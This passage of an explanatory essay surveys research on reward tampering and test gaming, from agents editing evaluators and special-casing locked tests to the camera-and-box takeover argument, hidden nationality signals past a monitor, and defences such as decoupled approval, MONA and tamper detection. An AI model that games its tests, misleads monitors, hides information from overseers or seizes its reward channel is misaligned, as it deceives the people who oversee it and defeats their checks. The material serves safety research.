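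The prompt for the unscripted agents asked them to improve the score and did not mention tampering or the test data. The agents ran on two small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (about seven billion). They tried to change the evaluator in half of the episodes. These attempts succeeded where the evaluator was editable, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. None succeeded where the evaluator was locked. The logs contain no attempts to read the test data in any regime.

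In the regime with a locked evaluator and readable test data, sealing worked and did not displace gaming upstream. The agents could no longer gain by tampering, and none of them used the upstream method still available to them, although it had worked in every scripted attack. The lock caused a modest delay, lengthening the median episode by 25 to 31 per cent. The detectors raised no false alarms in control episodes where the agent changed nothing.

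It is less clear whether other agents would behave the same way. Both models are far weaker than today's coding agents and may not have realized that reading the test data would help. They also had little chance to learn that tampering no longer worked, because each episode began in a fresh folder and Atinafu and Cohen did not train the models on the scores. In the cost model, displacement happens because the agent responds to losing its easiest option, but an agent that edits the evaluator out of habit may keep doing so.

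The attempt rate may also reflect the behavior of only one type of agent. The two types of unscripted agent had equal numbers of episodes, and the rate was one half for both language models, as it would be if one type always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen give no breakdown by type. They also count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason for it.

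The study covers only two weaknesses, and its detectors did not check for others, such as an agent corrupting the training data. The logs can also miss files that a separate process reads, so finding no leakage in the logs does not completely rule it out.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied larger models in *ImpossibleBench* and measured gaming without guessing at intentions. They took coding tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written description. If the description implies that a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5. They told the agents to put the description first and to leave the tests alone. An agent that passes has violated the description, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

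One collection contained 349 tasks from real software projects. When agents could edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with one altered value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent of the tasks with contradictory tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent. The other collection contained 103 self-contained programming problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one altered value.

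Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests. Hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work against the tests. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that restored performance on the solvable tasks and stopped the agents from rewriting the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

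How much a read-only test helps therefore depends on how a model cheats. On the contradictory software tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods more, using each of four methods more than 14 per cent of the time. Three of those four do not involve editing the tests. Displacement would mean that a model used those three more often once it could not edit the tests. The overall cheating rates for read-only tests cannot show whether that happened.

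### Passing a test without doing the task

A test runs a program on a few inputs and compares the results with expected values. An agent that can read the test but not change it still decides what the program does with those inputs. The program can detect a tested input and return the expected value, whatever it does on other inputs. It can also count its runs and change its answer the second time, which passes tests that expect both 4 and 5 for the same input. Both methods act upstream of the test, so the test is unaltered and its result is correct, because the program did give the expected answers.

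The remaining method is closer to tampering. In many programming languages, a programmer can define what an object counts as equal to. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text. The test file was unchanged, but part of the comparison ran in the agent's own code, so making a file read-only does not always seal the channel. A stricter test could convert the answer to plain text before comparing it, which would stop this method but not the other two.

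*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. An evaluator reduces everything an agent did to a single number or a pass/fail result, so very different behaviour can get the same score. A program that solves the problem and one that has memorized the tested answers both pass. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checks are narrow as well as objective, although people often assume that their objectivity makes them resistant to gaming.

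One proposed ranking puts methods of gaming in four levels, from padding answers with features that raters like to interfering with tests, logs or cameras. It predicts that systems will move up these levels as they become more capable. Two experiments fit that order badly. Agents built on very small models edited the evaluator in half of their episodes, while OpenAI's much larger models mostly special-cased the tests when one value was wrong. Editing an unlocked file takes less skill than getting past a locked one, so locking the evaluator may completely stop weak agents from cheating but only change how strong agents do it.

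The rates in *ImpossibleBench* probably overstate how often these models would cheat in ordinary work, because no honest solution could pass. Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating without relying on a lock. On the contradictory programming problems, stricter wording in the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. A similar change on the contradictory software tasks only reduced it from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving agents the option to stop and report a faulty task to a human worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

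Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the agents' records. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases in the programming problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in the software tasks. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted its task, and the monitor accepted the agent's justification that this was for "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Like a human rater, a monitor is a judge that an agent can mislead.

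### The box and the camera

A much more capable agent might investigate where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that it would then have a reason to take control of the source. Their argument is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its actions affect a numerical reward and chooses actions that increase it.

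Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the box is never wrong. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, describes how the agent could find out. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and the reward matches the paper.

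After that, the agent has reason to maximize what the camera sees. It can always make a high number slightly more secure by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The article concludes that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

Michael Cohen, the first of the three researchers, goes through the assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

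1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information about which hypothesis is right.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its options are rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
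6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The third of these assumptions fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game, so the program would not test the alternative. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up too many of them. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second. The first four assumptions give the agent a motive, but the prediction of disaster also needs the last two, which are about how much power the agent could gain.

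Sealing the channel stops the agent from altering the software that reads the image, the signal in the wire or the number stored in memory. Placing the piece of paper in front of the camera is input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, so signing the camera's output would not stop it. Engineers would also have to seal the space between the box and the camera. In the thought experiment that would be enough, because the camera could then see only the box, and the box is right by definition. Real principals have no such box. They might need a person to enter the number, and the agent could deceive or threaten that person without touching the equipment.

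A seal makes tampering detectable, which helps only if people can still stop the agent. When the interviewer suggests tamper-proof wires, Cohen replies that intervening is already hard for the agent in the model, since it "would really have to take over the world". People would notice anything less and switch the agent off. But a failed signature check would not deter an agent that had already taken over.

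### How much information a safe proxy needs

The magic box measures the goal perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead examines how much information an imperfect proxy must contain about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The paper models an agent that cares only about outcomes, knows exactly how its actions affect them, and chooses the plan that scores best on a proxy the designer fixed in advance.

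The paper defines a catastrophe using two baselines. The first is what an agent achieves with no information about the world or the goal. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is what a supremely capable agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary goal. This is much worse, because the agent skilfully rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

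Let T be that threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst −1. Let B be the value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. To keep the agent's expected result at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

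(1/p) × D bits

of information about the true reward, where

D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

D increases as B approaches zero, which roughly means that acceptable outcomes are rarer and take more information to pick out. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify alternatives. If each has a chance p of being attainable, the agent will go through about 1/p of them on average before it finds one it can reach.

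With T = 0.5 and B = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The paper's example, a coding agent, involves much larger numbers. An outcome for this agent is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions.

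How alarming the bound is therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. If the agent could reach some broad group, such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", half the time, then with the same T and B the bound would drop to 8 bits, though that might still not be enough. The paper argues that grouping is unlikely to help much, but it assumes that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about that assumption.

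The paper also describes how such an agent might fail while maintaining an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, and the number of outages really does fall. It then modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Locking the simulator would prevent the second step and might expose the first, but it would not catch settings that pass every simulated test and still cause a blackout in conditions the tests leave out.

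A weaker agent may never find such settings. To model limited capability, the paper has the agent maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the default)

The default is the harmless, uninformed behaviour of the first baseline, and λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. The agent in effect maximizes the proxy when λ is very large, and hardly departs from the default when λ is near zero. The paper uses this setup to prove that an agent limited in this way can benefit from a proxy with very little information, provided that some versions of the default behaviour are better than others, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. AI developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training, or stop training early.

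The theorem explains how a flawed score can be useful for years and then become dangerous as agents improve, even though the score and the lock have not changed. It does not identify the right proxy or the right λ, and the limit on optimization also limits how much good the agent can do.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Both arguments are about agents that choose their actions to maximize a reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that training does not necessarily produce such agents. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. In Turner's view, the training process uses reward to adjust a neural network,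 and the resulting system may care about something other than reward.

The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to breeding dogs. Someone picks the dog in a litter that is best at a task, breeds from it and repeats this with each new litter. The later dogs are good at the task, but none of them knows about the selection.

Cohen replies that some agents have to learn what to aim for. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success, and it can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without aiming for it. The first reply is convincing for agents that must work out new goals, but less convincing for a system trained on one narrow task, which Cohen accepts may just pursue the task. A later note restricts Turner's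 essay to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the environment for planning. Cohen's agents plan with such a model, so the two sides are partly discussing different systems.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that developers usually stop training a system before they release it. After that, the system is not explicitly maximizing anything, but it might still behave as if it were. The paper calls for research on when such systems are safe.

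The objection weakens the prediction that agents will seize control of their rewards, but it does much less to rule out ordinary upstream gaming, because an agent can game a test without wanting reward. If special-casing passes the tests during training, it is reinforced, whatever the system's goals. When developers lock the evaluator during training, editing it no longer brings reward, but any shortcut that passes the intact tests still does. Displacement is therefore more likely in models that have trained against a locked evaluator than in models that encounter one for the first time, as those in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment did.

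## When a sealed channel is enough, and what to add when it is not

A sealed channel is all a principal needs if either of these conditions holds:

- The measured quantity is itself the goal, so that Q = G.
- Every affordable way to raise the measured quantity also achieves the goal.

If Q = G, it does not matter what the agent wants or how capable it is, but if the principal relies on shortcuts being too hard to be worth taking, both the agent's options and the stakes matter. The windshield installers had no easy way to raise their count without installing windshields, so the firm could safely pay them by the piece.

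In the model city, whether sealing is enough depends on the stakes. Let c be the cost of the first unit of spraying. A city that receives a bonus of b per unit will not spray if c is at least b. A city that has to reach a target T will not spray if c is at least T/α, the cost of the last unit of honest effort when the city reaches the target by honest effort alone. With α = 1 and c = 1.5, sealing is enough for any target up to 1.5, but not for the earlier target of 10.

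### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closest to making the measured quantity the goal. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

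Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result, because a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. As Reddy and Karmakar (2026) write in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". The channel must still be sealed, because a doctored kernel could accept anything. But if the kernel is sound and intact and the goal is a correct proof, an AI can get a proof accepted only by producing a correct one.

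The remaining gap is between the formal statement and what people meant by it. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If a formal version covered only points with real part above 1, it would be vacuously true, because the function has no zeros there. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would teach us nothing new about primes. People have to catch such a mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

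It also matters whether a correct proof is the goal. A mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true may get little from 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November. The kernel doesn't measure brevity or insight, so an AI rewarded only for accepted proofs would have no reason to supply either.

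### Can reality be gamed?

Reddy and Karmakar want to extend this kind of reliability beyond mathematics. They argue that human ratings, reward models and AI judges are all models of correctness, and that a strong enough optimizer eventually games any fixed model. Reality, they write, "cannot be gamed, only predicted". They propose that an AI system state its reasoning as claims with probabilities. A learned model would score the claims immediately, and real outcomes would later settle some of them and be used to correct the model.

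In their most relevant experiment, they trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to write short Python programs and compared four sources of reward. Three used the same simple scoring model, which judged programs by surface features and structure without running them. The fourth ran each program's tests.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final result when the tests were run |
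|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Scoring model, updated with an AI judge's opinions | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scoring model, updated by running 10% of the programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running the tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The model with the highest reward wrote the worst programs. Its real results rose to 0.617 during training and then collapsed, and it ended up writing very short, useless answers. Running a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage and worked better than having an AI judge assess the same number. These figures come from one training run per method, with a deliberately weak scoring model.

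Learned scoring does not always fail this badly. In a separate test, Reddy and Karmakar used different scoring methods to pick the best of many randomly generated programs. In a tiny programming language, a weak scoring model's picks eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew. In a richer language, the weak model's picks leveled off, and a stronger model's picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

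The experiments define a good program as one that passes when run, so they do not show that execution is immune to gaming. This definition is also why the two numbers in the table's last row are equal. If the goal is a program that works on every input, the tests cover only a sample of those inputs. The coding agents that special-cased their tests would have earned full reward from execution.

Prediction has a similar weakness when the predictor can affect the outcome. Suppose an AI system that manages a city's street-cleaning has to forecast the probability that tomorrow's reading will be under 60. Its penalty is (p − y)², where p is its forecast and y is 1 if the reading is under 60 and 0 otherwise. If the chance is one half, the best forecast is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. If the system raises the chance to 95 per cent by sending a water truck to spray the street at the inlet, it can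 forecast 0.95 and reduce its expected penalty to 0.0475.

Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that a system could learn to make reality predictable in undesirable ways, and they call this an open, safety-critical design problem. They also concede that their method moves trust to the measuring equipment, the schedule for settling claims and the rules for choosing them.

Their slogan is therefore right about forgery, but it overlooks what the agent can do upstream of the measurement. An agent cannot falsify what happened, but somebody has to choose which events count towards the reward, and the agent can cause those events without serving the goal. The slogan holds where the executed outcome is what the principal wants. Where it is not, real outcomes are still better training data than opinions, as long as a sealed channel keeps them genuine.

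### More measurements, at times nobody can predict

When a measurement covers only part of the goal, the principal can measure more of the goal. In United States air monitoring, the agent knows which part will go unmeasured. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles only every sixth day, because the usual method requires staff to collect a filter and send it to a laboratory. The agency publishes each year's measurement dates in advance.

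Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days. The air around these sites contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been clean. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such gap, and it disappeared at six-day sites when the monitor was retired.

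Local governments may have helped coordinate this. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, their public warnings asking people to pollute less were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many makers of wood products, a dirty industry that often runs below full capacity. Zou found that polluters cut back on monitored days and did not pollute more on other days to compensate. Residents got slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the readings made the air look that clean all year.

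Secret, random dates would remove the advantage of knowing the calendar. Suppose a city can lower its pollution by 12 micrograms on any day it chooses, and does so only on the 61 monitored days of the year. Its reported average falls by 12, while its true average falls by only 2. If the city does not know the dates, cleaning the air on 61 days lowers both averages by about 2, apart from chance variation. The EPA chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

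Measuring every day also solves the problem. The EPA estimates that a site costs about $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily monitoring would add about $12 million to the whole particle network's annual cost of $48 million.

Neither change stops a truck that sprays the inlet every day. More monitors can, if the city has to spray each inlet separately. In the model, a unit of spraying at one of n inlets improves the average by only 1/n, so it earns the city b/n. Suppose the bonus b is 1 and the first unit of spraying costs 0.3. That unit earns the city 1 with a single monitor but only 0.25 with four, so with four monitors spraying is not worth its cost and sealing is enough again. Extra monitors do not help against actions that affect every inlet at once, such as a warning that clears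 the roads for a day.

A satellite adds an independent check because a city cannot easily spray 100 square kilometres. But the satellite in Zou's study passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, so a ministry that paid cities by its readings would give them a reason to shift pollution to the afternoon. Satellite readings work best as a check when no reward depends on them, as in the studies of China's monitors.

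Sealing supports these additions. It can keep the random dates secret, although the staff who load the filters have to know them. It also makes comparisons more informative. When a signed reading disagrees with the satellite, an inspector can set aside tampering with the file and look for what is different about the air at the inlet.

### Rewarding approved actions

Another approach is to reward the agent for actions that a supervisor approves of, rather than for the reading. A ministry could pay for new buses because its engineers expect them to reduce pollution, and refuse to pay for water trucks. But approval can also be corrupted if an agent can influence the supervisor or the record of the supervisor's approval.

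*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for this situation. At each step, the agent's current policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The supervisor's answer then makes the action the agent asked about more or less likely in future, whatever the agent did.

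Suppose the agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever answer the supervisor gives. The recorded answers are:

| Question to the supervisor | The agent works | The agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent work? | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Should the agent tamper? | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that works half the time gets average feedback of 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The agent learns to work because tampering raises both averages equally, which preserves the true difference of 1.

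The team tested the method in a simulated world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The agent's task is to collect apples, including a valuable one behind a locked door.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
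| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

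The secure channel gave the best score, and the 6 per cent of episodes with tampering were presumably accidents. Decoupled approval is therefore most useful where nobody can build such a channel. Kumar and colleagues have human supervisors in mind, whose preferences cannot be secured the way a block can be bolted down. They count it as tampering if a personal assistant gets its user hooked on games because an addicted user is easier to please.

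The method assumes that tampering shifts all answers equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An agent might instead persuade the supervisor that one trick is a good idea. If tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, the averages in the example become 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to tamper. The experiment also used an artificial supervisor that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was much more reliable than a person's would be.

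### Plans that take several steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with agents that prepare their cheating in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so training can discover long plans that no supervisor understands. Under MONA, the agent chooses the action with the highest

(immediate reward) + (supervisor's approval)

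The supervisor bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be, never on what happens afterwards. The agent can still pursue long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the supervisor.

In one of the team's experiments, sealing the sensor would not protect it. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. Each box is worth 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can get both boxes into the hole and score twice.

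With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera once it could plan far enough ahead. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera immediately lowered its reward by 0.01 and earned no approval, and the extra point came too late to count.

Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not seen.

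In the other experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model did not convey nationality this way, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

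The cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. The team let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each loan case and used its result as the approval. The model again learned to put the nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to it.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the answers to known tests or telling users what they want to hear. It also gives up good plans that the supervisor cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor would not have approved it. In early 2025 they considered this loss too great for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

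Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has one to control its immediate reward and approval. Sealing the channel stops the agent from editing either number, but neither sealing nor MONA stops it from trying to mislead the supervisor about the action it is proposing.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

An agent that puts a picture in front of a camera usually knows that it has done so. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes using this knowledge. The agent builds a model of the world from everything it has observed and done, and its reward depends on the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard gives the example of an owner who can't see their dogs but is content because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about the dogs, not about the sight of them.

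For a goal that is either achieved or not, such as having a real diamond in the goal area, the reward could be

P(the diamond is there, given everything the agent has observed and done)

Suppose the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens. A reward based on the image would be 1. But the agent remembers the tape and may put the chance of a real diamond at 2 per cent, so a reward based on its belief would be 0.02. To get a reward near 1, the agent has to move a diamond and make sure it has arrived.

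This removes the motive for the trick, and no amount of sealing the camera would do that. But Everitt and colleagues attach several conditions to it:

- The reward program must read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might write "90 per cent likely to be in state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a program made for the first would reward the opposite behaviour in the second.
- The agent must have no reason to change its own model. Everitt and colleagues achieve this by having it plan as if it will always use its present model, and by assuming that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.
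- The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. A model trained to predict observations has no reason to keep track of anything that never shows up in them.

The designer must also specify the right belief to reward. An AI system rewarded for its beliefs about the air at the inlet would still send the water truck, since the truck really cleans that air. The reward has to depend on the system's beliefs about the air that residents breathe, and the system needs some sensors away from the inlet to form those beliefs accurately. Hibbard notes a related difficulty, which is that the designer has to describe the important objects, for example with text or images, before the agent has built its model, and the description may match nothing in that model. Hibbard's case also rests on two worked examples, without a proof for a broad class of agents.

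The approach is weaker if the agent must also learn what it should value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes deceiving oneself about the world from shifting the evidence about the goal. An agent with a fixed goal of Hibbard's kind has no incentive to deceive itself, but one that is still learning its goal from evidence may steer that evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

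Sealed sensors are useful here too because trustworthy readings help keep the agent's beliefs about the world accurate, but the program that turns those beliefs into reward also needs protection. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to stay secure indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

### Asking why the reading is good

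Reading an AI system's beliefs is itself an unsolved problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The AI can predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions, including actions that remove the diamond but make the cameras show it anyway. To make these predictions, the AI may need to know whether the diamond is still safe, but people watching the screens cannot tell.

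We could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on examples where people know the answer, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two ways it might learn to answer. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Both give the same answers on every example where people are right, so the training does not favour the translator. They differ only when somebody has fooled the cameras, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

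The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later discussed further proposals from other researchers and gave, for each one, one or two counterexamples that would probably defeat it. There is some evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and in which researchers found patterns related to truth in the models' internal activity without labelled examples. It proposes training a model under many levels of supervision, from poor to good, and then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator.

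*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into a test with known answers. Each example describes a series of events and comes with several measurements. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they are sometimes all positive even though the desired outcome did not occur. A detection method starts from a model that predicts the measurements well, and it is not allowed to use the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

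In one dataset, the vault is a short computer program. After a "protector" and a "robber" change its contents, three measurements record the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other code replaces the functions that report the shine and print the list.

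Sealing would expose this theft. The hardness reading is accurate because the rock is hard, but the genuine functions would report too little shine and no diamond. A better-prepared thief could leave a hard rock, a shiny piece of glass and an object whose printed name is "Diamond". All three sealed measurements would then be correct, but the vault would still contain no diamond. To catch this, a detector has to determine why the measurements are positive.

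The team's detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. The team created the fake successes by hand or with a language model that wrote stories, so the benchmark does not measure how well the methods would work on an AI that had learned during training to tamper.

Later experiments have had more success in getting models to reveal what they know. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes one that recovered almost all of the hidden ability of models made to underperform. Researchers first trained the models on examples from a weaker model, then used the weaker model to reward them. Other teams have tried to extract secrets that they had planted in models, or facts that censored models withhold. But the paper points out that nobody had built these models to resist such methods.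 A vault's owner would need a method that still works on an AI that has learned to hide the theft.

All of this research depends on examples where people can be sure of the truth. If an agent could edit the measurements in the trusted set, the detector would learn from false examples. Sealed sensors keep those readings genuine, but someone still has to open the vault and check that the diamond is there.
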